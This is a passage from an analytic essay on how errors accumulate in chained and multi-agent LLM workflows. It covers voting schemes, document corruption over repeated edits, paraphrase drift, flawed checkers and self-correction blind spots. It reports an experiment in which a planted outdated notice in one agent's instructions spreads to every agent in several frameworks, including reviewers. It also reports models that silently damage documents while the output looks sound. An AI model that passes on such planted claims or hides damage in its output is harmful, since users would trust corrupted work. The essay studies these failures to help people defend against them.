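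Finding a good way to divide a task can be most of the difficulty. Anchan and Sen cite Jwalapuram and colleagues, who compared six systems that automatically organise several agents. A simple vote among one model's answers beat these systems in almost every test, often at less than a tenth of the cost. On one task that needed a lot of context, the automatic systems failed, while a division designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

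Meyerson and colleagues took one step towards automating the division of a problem into parts, which they tested on long multiplication. Some calls to gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a problem in two, others solved the parts or combined the results, and further calls voted on the proposals at each stage. Success rose with the number of votes. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit by five-digit problem in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. Although the model had to work out how to split each problem, multiplication still has exact answers and well-known methods.

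Voting by exact match also requires that the answer have only one correct form. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that a vote among five samples improved scores by only 2.0 percentage points on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and by 0.5 points on a test in which models call software functions. Correct programs can differ in wording, which splits the vote. The paper proposes judging candidates by running them, which suits code but not most prose. It also reports that giving the models different roles, such as a sceptic and a minimalist, made their failures less likely to coincide.

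MAKER would best suit the twenty-four tasks in the bicycle study that extract figures. If each is right 99% of the time, there is a 79% chance that all are right. Sampling answers to each task until one leads by two votes would raise this to 99.8%, assuming independent errors. The same rule would be useless for drafting half the paper, since no two drafts would match. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could compare the meaning of answers instead, but the vote would then depend on a fallible judge, as in Christiano's scheme.

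A further difficulty is that voting would help a pure predictor only on steps that the author it imitates usually gets right. gpt-4.1-mini is a trained assistant, and its most likely answer to a Hanoi step is usually right. But if most people would misread a certain table, a faithful predictor of a typical person would misread it in most samples too, and voting wouldn't correct the error.

Meyerson and colleagues also see a safety benefit in very small steps. Each call gets little information and can influence little, people can audit it separately, and a small model is often enough. They argue that it would also be harder for independent calls to cooperate on something harmful. This resembles the case for asking a predictor for human-level steps, but it relies on limiting what each call can access and do, so the model doesn't have to be a predictor. The Towers of Hanoi couldn't test this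 safety argument, because the puzzle has only one permitted move at a time.

### When a stored result is safe to reuse

MAKER never rechecks a position it has accepted, so its repair rate is zero. This is safe only if the position is correct and contains everything later calls need. In the puzzle, the arrangement of the disks and the last move are enough. But a paragraph that summarises three articles leaves out details that a later step may need.

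Anchan and Sen call the reliability lost when one agent passes a summary to the next the *handoff tax*. They compare it with the errors that a single agent makes as its context fills up. In their main example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. It fails on about 1% of transactions with a fresh context, but without a break its error rate reaches 5% by the twenty-second transaction and 19% by the hundredth. Each handoff lowers reliability by about 2%. These values are illustrative. A 2% loss at each handoff would by itself ruin half of all chains within 35 handoffs. For a 95% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle, a handoff would have to fail less than once in 20 million times, even if the voting were perfect.

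They then measured the two drawbacks for one model on a real ledger task, and predicted from these measurements that agents that each did five steps would do better than a single agent on chains of more than about ten steps. They tested chains of 20, 50 and 100 steps. The divided system did better at each length, with success rates within nine percentage points of the prediction. They didn't test chains near the predicted crossover at about ten steps.

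Many systems use a checker instead of a vote. They generate answers until one passes or they run out of tries. Liu and colleagues show that, for a fixed model and checker, more attempts don't make the accepted answers more accurate. Extra attempts only make it more likely that one passes. Suppose 80% of answers are right, and the checker passes 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 2.6% of accepted answers are wrong, whether the system allows one attempt or a hundred. At that rate, forty accepted answers would all be right 35% of the time.

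Voting is different because each extra vote in the required lead makes the accepted answer more likely to be right. With the same 80% accuracy and no checker, requiring a lead of five votes would get all forty steps right 96% of the time, using about eight votes per step. However, this again requires exact answers and independent errors. Unlike voting, a checker can work when right answers are rare. If only 8% of answers are right, a perfect checker would find at least one among 32 attempts 93% of the time.

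Liu and colleagues derive a limit for a whole chain in which nothing repairs an accepted error. It is the p^n formula again, with p as the accuracy of the accepted answers. A 95% chance of getting forty steps right requires that fewer than about 1 in 780 accepted answers be wrong. The limit applies to everything the chain carries forward, including any reasoning stored with a step's final figure. If a checker examines only the figure, errors in that reasoning can cause errors in a later call.

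The paper's experiments don't test this directly. Four DeepSeek models attempted two mathematics problems in sequence. They solved the second 36.2% of the time when the prompt contained nothing from the first, 57.2% when it contained the first answer, and 58.3% when it also contained the reasoning. The problems were unrelated, so the first answer couldn't help with the second, and differences in the prompts' instructions may explain much of the gap. A wrong first answer also didn't have to harm the second, unlike a wrong disk position in the Towers of Hanoi, which affects every later move.

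## Documents damaged by repeated editing

MAKER's exact-match voting is of little use for most office documents. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured errors in such documents over long chains of edits without using human graders. They tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields, including recipes, subtitles, crystal structures and program code. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of 25% of the content.

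### Making an edit and undoing it

Each task in the study is a pair of instructions, and the second reverses the first. The model carries out the first instruction, then receives the result and the second instruction in a fresh call. A perfect model would return the original document, so the researchers can compare the document before and after this round trip without needing a correct version of the intermediate edit. Ten round trips in a row make a chain of 20 edits.

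One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. In one task, the model splits the ledger into a separate file for each expense category, then merges the files in date order. In other tasks, it splits the ledger by recipient, converts the amounts to euros, or rewrites everything in a different bookkeeping format, and then reverses the change.

Suppose the ledger has 100 transactions that count equally. The model splits it by category and merges it again but loses four travel expenses, so the score is 96%. Converting the amounts to euros and back changes one payment from $240 to $204, which lowers the score to 95%. Splitting by recipient and merging then puts ten payments under the wrong names, and the score drops to 85%. All three versions look like proper ledgers. Each new call to the model receives only the current version, so it has no record of the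 four missing transactions.

Each type of document has its own scoring program. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and compares them with the original, weighting ingredients at 40%, steps at 40% and tips at 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it considerably. A "25% loss" is therefore a drop in a weighted score, and some of the content counted as lost may still be in the document, but with errors.

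A model could get a perfect score by returning the document unchanged. To check for this, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify about 12,400 edits. In 93.8% of them, the tested model had tried to carry out all or part of the instruction. In 16.7%, it had tried only part. Partial edits are easier to undo, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

### Results for 20 edits

The table gives the average score of six of the models. The last column gives the share of chains in which at least one round trip lowered the score by ten points or more.

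| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Chains with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

The 19 models lost half of the content on average. Short tests did not reliably predict how models would do over long chains. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, but were 16 points apart after 20. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Seventeen models met this standard for Python code, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on repetitive, structured files than on prose.

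The researchers gave four GPT models simple tools for reading and writing files and running Python. The models' final scores were about six points lower on average than without tools, and GPT 5.4's score was three points lower. The tasks required understanding the text, so a short program could seldom do them, and the models wrote out many of the files without using code. With tools, the models also had to process two to five times as much input.

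Repeated editing damaged longer documents more, at least for the one model and five fields that the researchers tested. With documents of 1,000 tokens, GPT 5.4 scored 97.3% after two edits and 91.4% after 20. With documents of 10,000 tokens, it scored 90.1% after two edits and 59.9% after 20. The gap between short and long documents grew from about 7 points to more than 31.

The main test also included files on the same topic that the task didn't need. The ledger, for example, came with the organisation's reimbursement policy. Removing such files raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20. In a separate run of 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9% after 20 edits to 58.7% after 100, and it was still falling at the end.

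### Why 1.4% per edit is misleading

If damage were steady, each edit would leave the same share x of the content damaged, and after 20 edits

(1 − x)^20 = 0.75, so x = 1 − 0.75^(1/20) = 1.4%.

This has the form p^n, but here it gives the share of content that survives, not the chance that a chain has no errors. A user might conclude that each edit to a 100-line document spoils one or two lines, and that an occasional quick check is enough.

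The three best models lost an average of 2.0% per edit over the first ten edits, but only 0.8% over the last ten. One reason is that most documents had fewer than ten tasks, so some tasks were repeated, and a repeated task does less new damage. GPT 5.4 ended at 87.1% when a single task was repeated ten times, compared with 66.9% on the same documents when the tasks varied. Another reason is that difficult documents tend to fail early, which leaves fewer to fail later.

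Few documents lost close to the average of about a quarter of their content. Many had only slight damage, and many others lost about half. GPT 5.4 got through all 20 edits without a severe failure in 45% of its chains. In the other 55%, severe failures accounted for an average loss of about 48 points. Smaller losses averaged about 6 points per chain across all chains.

Better models differed mainly in having fewer chains with severe failures. Only 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains had a severe failure, but those chains still lost about 50 points each to such failures. A user who checks a few edits is likely to see good work and may miss the bad edit. If one of 20 edits does nearly all the damage, checking four at random catches it only 20% of the time.

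Some severe failures are easy to miss even in the finished document. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which makes a document visibly shorter. In the two Claude 4.6 models, deletion accounted for only about a quarter of the damage, and the rest was content that was present but wrong.

Each edit was a fresh call, so the model's input included the damaged document but not a conversation full of its earlier mistakes. The damage could still have affected the model much as the altered records did in the running-sum experiment. Loss per edit fell, which doesn't suggest such an effect, but the repeated tasks could have hidden it. All 19 models were trained assistants, so the study doesn't show how a pure predictor would treat a damaged ledger.

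### Microsoft's reply and later tests

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a response to discussion of the paper, describes the study as a stress test and puts the loss for strong models at 19–34%. It warns against treating the study's simple set of tools as representative of commercial products. Microsoft says such products can reduce the damage by checking the work and using software made for the task, but it gives no figures for how much this helps.

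The test is artificial, because few people have ten changes made to a document and then undone. But it also leaves out some difficulties of real work, such as vague instructions and documents much longer than a few thousand tokens, so it doesn't predict how much damage an ordinary project would suffer.

The newest model in the study dates from March 2026, and no scores for later models seem to be public. Later models would probably score higher, since OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. *DocOps* (2026), a different test of document editing, still found that performance dropped substantially when agents had to track more steps and preserve a document's structure.

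### Drift over repeated rewriting

Most of the damage in the editing study could be traced to a particular step by comparing successive versions, so it is not drift in the strict sense. Rewriting tasks give better examples. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. One text reported a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs had fallen off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, the text reported a $50,000 fine for a bus. After 50, it reported $50,000 in compensation for a bus struck by a rock, and after 100, the compensation went to a small car.

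The researchers split each text into single facts and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check them against the original. When Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated news articles, accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. In a chain that passed through four languages each round, only 5.4% of the facts were still correct after ten rounds and 4% after 100, so nearly all the loss came in the first ten rounds. Rephrasing in English also caused steady losses.

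A stricter prompt reduced the drift, and so did a lower temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random. At a temperature near zero, accuracy in the French chain dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stopped falling, presumably because the text had reached a form that further rounds of translation left unchanged. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and larger ones may drift less.

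Newer models change meaning in subtler ways. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences, including 800 from radiology reports. For example, a statement that lung disease *may* explain a shadow might become a statement that it *does*. Another model compared the certainty of each original sentence with that of its paraphrase, and its judgements agreed with the average human judgement more closely than a typical person's did. One Claude 4.5 model had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

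If every sentence had an independent 20% chance of becoming more certain at each pass, and none became less certain again, 67% of sentences would be more certain after five passes. The observed share was lower, which suggests that some sentences are more likely to change than others, or that later passes undo some of the changes. For scientific findings, most of the shift came with the first paraphrase.

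Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it, so the changes don't cancel out over a long chain. Voting among three drafts of a paragraph may not remove them either, because all three could share the same shift. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that a model's revisions of different essays all moved the meaning in a similar direction, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, while human revisions varied more.

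A pure predictor would not necessarily do better, because people exaggerate too. Belem and colleagues cite research suggesting that media coverage makes about 30% of scientific findings sound more certain.

A simulated person could drift in a similar way. Suppose a predictor plays a cautious historian in a long interview. One answer leaves out a "perhaps", the next builds on the firmer claim, and after forty answers the historian sounds confident about everything. The last answer would look out of place beside the first, even though each one fits the few before it.

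### Undoing an edit

The study's method can also be used to check real work. After each edit, a fresh call undoes the edit on a copy, and a program compares the copy with the version before the edit. This doubles the number of edits and can give false alarms. If making and undoing an edit are equally likely to go wrong, about half of the alarms will come from errors in undoing an edit that was fine.

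This check misses errors that cancel out. Suppose the model converts the ledger to euros at a rate that is 10% too low, then uses the same rate to convert it back. Every amount in the euro version is wrong, but the restored ledger matches the original. Laban and colleagues think such cancellation is unlikely because models' errors vary at random. That is reasonable for slips, but a model that has the wrong rate may well use it both times.

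Many edits can't be undone, since nobody can recover, for example, two hundred passages of a novel from a one-page summary. Laban and colleagues made some edits reversible by having the model keep a record, such as a file listing the original order of the sections. But a record wouldn't help with a request to improve the style, because there is no single right way to reverse it.

### Comparing with a fixed source

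A check that compares each version only with the one before can miss large cumulative changes to a document. If it accepts any version that changes at most 2% of the content, 20 edits could change a third of the original without raising an alarm (1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%). A check that compares every version with the original and allows a total change of 5% would raise an alarm at the third 2% edit.

*On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026) describes a system of this kind. One model turns a document into a conversation, and another checks each turn against the document. If a turn isn't faithful, the first model rewrites it before continuing, so later turns can't build on the error. The fixed source would be the original character description for the simulated historian, and the articles and the user's original question for the bicycle study.

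This check can miss omissions. For example, every turn of a podcast can be faithful to the source document even if no one mentions the document's main finding. The check must also allow for changes that the user wanted. *WordInferBench* (2026), a test of editing in Word documents, scores the requested changes separately from the rest of the document, which should stay the same. But when a user asks for a whole report to be rewritten for a new audience, every part may need to change.

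The comparison must also use a measure that can detect the damage. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased medical notes five times. The notes became less useful for assigning diagnosis codes, which depends on finer details. They remained about as useful for predicting whether patients would return to hospital, so a check based only on that task would have missed the damage.

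Asking a model whether two versions of a document mean the same thing is not a reliable substitute for scoring them with a program. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 rate the similarity of documents and compared its ratings with the scores from their programs. For documents of similar length, the ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the scores. Some of the disagreement could come from errors in the programs, but the model often gave high ratings to documents with serious errors.

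### Searching for contradictions

Parts of a document can also be compared with each other, even if the original is lost. A change in one place often requires changes elsewhere. *LEDGER* (2026), which describes a system for editing long documents, includes 200 test cases of this kind. If a user changes a figure's caption, for example, the system has to find every paragraph that refers to the figure. Following such references takes much less work than comparing every pair of passages, but it misses contradictions between passages that don't refer to each other.

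In the Hack Club example, the four missing travel expenses would cause a contradiction only if the total appeared elsewhere. Suppose a summary gives travel costs of $3,000 and the remaining entries add up to $2,600. The search finds the conflict but doesn't show which figure is right. If the model changes the summary to $2,600, the document becomes consistent again but loses the last evidence of the missing expenses.

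An error that appears consistently throughout a document causes no contradiction. In the ledger with the wrong exchange rate, for example, all the totals add up. Comparing the ledger with the original dollar amounts would reveal the problem, but only if the checker has the right rate. That comparison fails when the original is wrong. If the treasurer typed $240 for a $204 receipt before the first edit, the amount can pass these checks after every edit, and only someone who looks at the receipt will find the mistake.

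## Pipelines in which models check and pass on each other's work

Few chains have an external record to check their steps against, so their builders often use another model call as the checker. How much this helps depends on the share of errors the checker catches and the share of correct steps it wrongly rejects.

Suppose 5% of steps are wrong, and the checker catches 80% of errors but rejects 5% of good steps. Out of 10,000 steps, 9,025 of the 9,500 good ones pass, and so do 100 of the 500 wrong ones, so 1.1% of the accepted steps are wrong. If the model redoes each rejected step until it passes, a 100-step chain has a 33% chance of containing no errors, up from 0.6% without the checker. The model makes only about 10% more attempts, though each attempt also needs a check.

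The next table adds a second checker with the same two rates.

| Checkers | Accepted steps that are wrong | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.6% |
| One | 1.1% | 33% |
| Two, fully independent | 0.23% | 79% |
| Two, where the second catches a fifth of the errors the first missed | 0.92% | 40% |
| Two with the same blind spots | 1.15% | 31% |

Each independent checker changes the odds that an accepted step is wrong by the same factor:

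odds after checking = odds before × (share of errors missed / share of good steps passed).

Here the factor is 0.20/0.95, or 0.21. A second checker with the same blind spots as the first misses every error the first missed. In the table it also rejects a few more good steps, so the result is slightly worse than with one checker. Two checkers are unlikely to be fully independent, since errors that get past one tend to be subtle. Voting has the same problem when the voters share errors.

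### Rewriting a step

False alarms do little harm in this example because the model redoes the rejected step and usually gets it right again. In many pipelines the reviewer rewrites the step itself, and a false alarm can then turn good work into bad. Let e be the error rate before review, c the share of errors the reviewer fixes, and b the share of good steps it spoils. Then

error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × b.

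A reviewer that fixes 80% of errors but spoils 5% of correct steps raises an error rate of 5% to 5.75%. Review adds more errors than it removes whenever b/c is greater than e/(1 − e), where e is the original error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer fixes, and b is the share of correct steps it spoils. A reviewer that fixes 80% of errors can spoil up to 4.2% of correct steps without raising the error rate if the original rate is 5%, but only 0.8% if the original rate is 1%. A reviewer that improved an older model's work may therefore make a better model's work worse.

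*Cross-Context Review* (2026) summarises research in which models sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones when they tried to correct themselves. It also cites a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, who found no successful self-correction based on a prompted model's own feedback, except on tasks unusually suited to it.

### Errors in a model's own work

A model may also catch fewer errors in its own work than in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) presented models with identical errors, either as part of their own output or as text from outside. The models often corrected an error in outside text but not the same error in their own. Tsui calls this gap a blind spot and measured it at 64.5% on average for 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

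If a checker catches 80% of errors in other models' work but misses 64.5% of those same errors when they appear in its own, it catches only 28% of its own errors. With the other rates unchanged, 3.8% of accepted steps would be wrong, and a 100-step chain would succeed 2% of the time instead of 33%.

The models seem able to correct these errors but don't start to. They used far more words that signal a correction when the error came from outside, and inserting "But" or "However" made them correct more of their own errors. Tsui found that models whose training contained few examples of error correction rarely produced such words in response to their own mistakes. This fits Razied's point that published documents seldom show their authors' mistakes being corrected, so a pure predictor could well have the same blind spot. (*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive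 Generation* (2026) proposes a mathematical explanation.)

A simple remedy is to have a fresh call review the work as if someone else had written it. *Cross-Context Review* recommends this but does not measure whether it removes the blind spot. A fresh call to the same model also has the same knowledge gaps, so it could still miss an error like the wrong exchange rate in the ledger.

Tsui's models date from 2025 or earlier, and no comparable figures for the leading models of 2026 seem to be public. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides some newer evidence on how models judge other models' work. In that study, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 graded 200 pairs of outputs, with one output in each pair coming from a run with a planted error. The two models' agreement on how much worse the output from that run was reached 0.93 for factual errors and 0.75 for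 invented content, where 1 means identical grades. They agreed less about whether an output was faithful to its sources, which is what a checker in the bicycle study would mostly have to judge.

High agreement doesn't prove that the grades are right, because models that make the same mistakes would also agree. The researchers then used the average of the two models' grades as the standard for choosing a cheaper judge. The document-editing study was less encouraging, since GPT 5.4 often gave high ratings to badly damaged documents.

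### Single agents and teams

A checker also uses part of a project's budget. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team that had the same total budget for reasoning. In the first, the agents worked independently and a final stage joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, a coordinator divided the task among the agents and checked their results before combining them. In the third, the agents debated until they reached a consensus. In the fourth, a hybrid, the agents had a coordinator but could also message each other.

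The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested nine models on most of the tasks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. The table gives average success rates for three of the five arrangements.

| Task set | Single agent | Independent agents | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
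| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% |

Teams did best on the financial tasks, which divide naturally. One agent could read a company's filings while another followed news about regulation and a third looked at its operations. PlanCraft, by contrast, requires a short series of moves that depend on each other. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, placed the stone and made the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

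With a fixed budget, this extra work leaves less for reasoning. A single agent took about 7 turns per task and a team with a coordinator took about 28. At the average budget of 4,800 tokens, the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the team had about 170. A checker can still reduce errors overall if the original work gets somewhat worse. The checker in the opening example would do so unless the smaller budget raised the error rate per step from 5% to above 20%. If it caught only 28% of errors, the limit would be 6.5%.

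Across all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. Kim and colleagues' most robust finding is that teams do little better, or do worse, when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. One exception was Workbench, where debate raised the score from 63% to 66%. Teams don't always help below that threshold either. A coordinator did not help on BrowseComp-Plus or Terminal-Bench, where single agents scored well below 45%. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, because Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified had only 20 tasks for each combination, with margins of error that were typically 20 percentage points either way.

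### What the factor of 17.2 measures

People also often quote this paper's claim that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that a coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. These numbers can't be multiples of the number of failed tasks, because single agents failed on 53% of tasks on average, and 17.2 times that would be more than 900%.

The current version of the paper defines two factors. The task-level factor is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, and Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. In their results, the average success rate is 46.6% for single agents, 37.0% for independent agents and 46.3% for teams with a coordinator, which gives factors of 1.18 for the independent agents and 1.01 for the coordinated teams. The numbers 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which estimate from the text of the runs how much extra work coordination failures between agents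 caused.

It is unclear what a trace-level factor of 17.2 means for independent agents, which exchange no messages. The paper's breakdown of errors gives them a coordination failure rate of zero. The trace-level factor also had no significant effect on success once the researchers accounted for other features, such as efficiency. The result for independent agents is not evidence about voting, because their final stage didn't compare the answers.

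The factual error rates are better evidence of what checking achieved. Arrangements with a coordinator or debate had 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, and 31.4% fewer on the financial tasks, where numerical answers were easier to check. If a pipeline's steps were wrong 5% of the time, a 22.7% reduction would lower this to 3.9%, and a 100-step chain would still have only a 2% chance of success.

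A coordinator reduced omissions most, from between 16% and 25% to 8.3%, and numerical errors only slightly, from between 21% and 24% to 18.3%. In the hybrid teams, where agents could also message each other, numerical errors rose to 26.4%, and coordination failures reached 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for teams with only a coordinator. The added messaging seems to have created more mistakes than it caught.

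### How a false claim spreads

In the two-state model of repair, the chance that a step goes wrong is fixed. In a team, this chance can rise as more agents repeat a false claim. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this as an infection. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to each agent that reads its output with probability β. An agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability δ. If an agent reads k others that all hold the claim, the chance that it adopts the claim in the next round is

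1 − (1 − β)^k.

Xie and colleagues estimated β = 0.37 for agents that all talk to each other, which gives 37% with one such neighbour and 84% with four.

When few agents hold the claim, it spreads if

β × ρ > δ,

where ρ is a measure of how closely the network is connected, called its spectral radius. If every agent reads the same number of others, ρ equals that number. In a group of five agents that all read each other, ρ is 4. If β is 0.1, the agents must drop the claim more than 40% of the time in each round to stop it from spreading. At β = 0.37, even dropping it after one round isn't enough, because each agent will have passed it to about one and a half others by then.

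This condition applies to groups whose outputs circulate. In a strictly one-way pipeline, ρ is zero, so a claim can't multiply in this sense, but it can still pass through every step to the final result. The p^n formula is the better guide for such a pipeline.

The researchers' fitted curves closely matched how planted claims spread through several types of network. However, their estimates of δ ranged from zero to 0.025, so the agents almost never dropped a claim. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the threshold, because no team corrected errors often enough to be near it. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

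One experiment tested how far an incidental error spreads by putting a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source into the first agent's instructions in six common software frameworks for teams of agents. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including in some teams with a reviewer or a quality-assurance role. A reviewer with no other information about the data source would have had little basis for rejecting the notice.

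How far a claim spread also depended on where it started. In the two frameworks where a manager passes work to the others, a claim that started with the manager spread to all the agents. Claims that started with an ordinary worker had infection rates of only 16% in one framework and 10% in the other. For the bicycle study, this means that the original plan deserves more checking than any one of the twenty-four extracts.

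Authority also seems to matter. When the researchers put a bare false claim into an ordinary message instead of the first agent's instructions, it reached the final result in at most 12% of runs in nearly all settings, but 47% in one. So agents can ignore unsupported claims, and the high rates for the planted notice don't show how far an ordinary mistake would spread.

Xie and colleagues also report that more error had accumulated when they intervened later. The number of affected rounds rose from 1.0 when they intervened at step 2 to 3.9 at step 6. The measure counts errors made before the intervention, so it rises almost by definition. The increase doesn't show that agents become more reluctant to accept a correction.

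### Blocking single claims

Their countermeasure sits between the agents, splits each message into single claims, and compares each claim with a record of those it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender for rewriting. If the record doesn't settle a claim, the countermeasure can either pass it on with a warning or check it separately against outside evidence, depending on how much the user wants to spend.

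The researchers tested this method against planted false claims, some written to look authoritative. The table compares the method with having each agent review its own message and with two existing kinds of guard. A result is usable if it is finished and free of the planted claim.

| Method | Free of the claim | Usable results | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
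| Guard that checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Guard on which agent may hand work to which | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| Claim by claim, cheapest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim by claim, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The two existing guards kept the false claim out of most results but usually left no usable result. When they blocked a message, they also blocked its good content, whereas in the opening example the model redid each rejected step until it passed. The claim-by-claim method blocks less material and requests a correction. Its strictest setting used almost three times as many tokens as the setting that used the fewest, for a gain of five percentage points.

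Finding errors without blocking them barely helped. When the researchers removed the blocking stage from the strict version, 3.1% of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no countermeasure. The version without blocking still used nearly five times as many tokens as the pipeline with no countermeasure.

The separate check used a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and many projects would have no such source. The record of confirmed claims could also spread errors. If the system wrongly confirmed one claim, it would then approve others that followed from it and might reject true claims that contradicted it.

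### Predicting the damage

Yu and colleagues use measurements of individual agents to estimate which workflows are most sensitive to errors, which a builder would want to know before running a large project. They run the same question with and without a planted error, and a judge model scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. From these scores they fit one set of numbers for how errors in the source and in other agents' messages change an agent's input, and another for how a change in its input affects its output.

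In a simple pipeline, these effects multiply. If a planted error changes the first agent's input by 0.8, and three agents in a row each pass on 70% of any change, the final output changes by

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.27.

The actual method tracks four kinds of error together, including factual errors and invented content. It uses tables of numbers (matrices) in place of the single 0.7, because one kind of error in the input can lead to a different kind in the output. When several agents pass their output to one agent, the method adds up their effects.

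The main study used three Qwen models in six workflows, including a sequence of agents, parallel voting, debate and a hierarchy. The method's ranking of how strongly errors would affect the output had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 means the same order. Fitting the final change directly to the planted error, leaving out the agents in between, gave 0.47. In a wider test on ten question sets, the method's correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

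The method was much worse at predicting the size of the change. In the main study, its average error was between 0.22 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the 0.25 to 0.26 of the direct fit. On questions about photosynthesis, the correlation was fairly high at 0.82, but the average error was 0.39. A builder could use the method to compare two workflows but not to calculate how often either would fail, because it predicts changes in content, not the chance of a wrong answer. The judge model also received information about the planted errors, so its scoring was not fully blind, although its instructions said not to treat that information as evidence.

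Yu and colleagues found that when all the agents in a workflow received the same factual error, accuracy fell by between 16 and 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. In one group, whose agents all communicated with each other, it fell from 38% to 8%. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points on average. Adding agents therefore offers little protection if they all start from the same wrong source.

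Two differences between the tests could explain why an error at one agent had a small effect here, while the notice spread through whole teams. In the test with the notice, Xie and colleagues counted agents that relied on a false claim, whereas the measure here was wrong final answers. The questions here also came with supporting documents, so the other agents could often notice the error, while teams had no sign that the notice about the data source was out of date.

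The method can also help choose which agent to repair. The researchers disabled some of the agents in each workflow, then used the method to find the agent with the largest decline that the agents before it didn't explain. Restoring that agent's original instructions raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the intact workflow's 32%, and worked better than restoring the agent whose own output had changed the most. However, the method compares each damaged run with a healthy run on the same question, and a builder with a healthy run would already have that run's answer.

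## Long projects checked by tests, proof checkers and experts

Some work can be checked without a healthy run for comparison or a model's judgement. A compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of its language. A test fails when a program gives the wrong result. Projects from 2026 relied on outside checks to very different degrees. Nearly every step of a software port had to pass one, as did fewer than half of the main results in a collection of mathematics. The most important decisions in two AI research projects did not have to pass any.

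### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. By 2026 it had 535,496 lines of code in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and many of its bugs came from releasing memory too early, twice or never. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects most code that makes these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how copies of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 translated the whole program in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner has an interest in the outcome because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him.

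He began by talking with Claude for about three hours about how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other copies of Claude worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a table. After a trial on three files, the system translated all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. About 64 copies ran at once and wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked yet.

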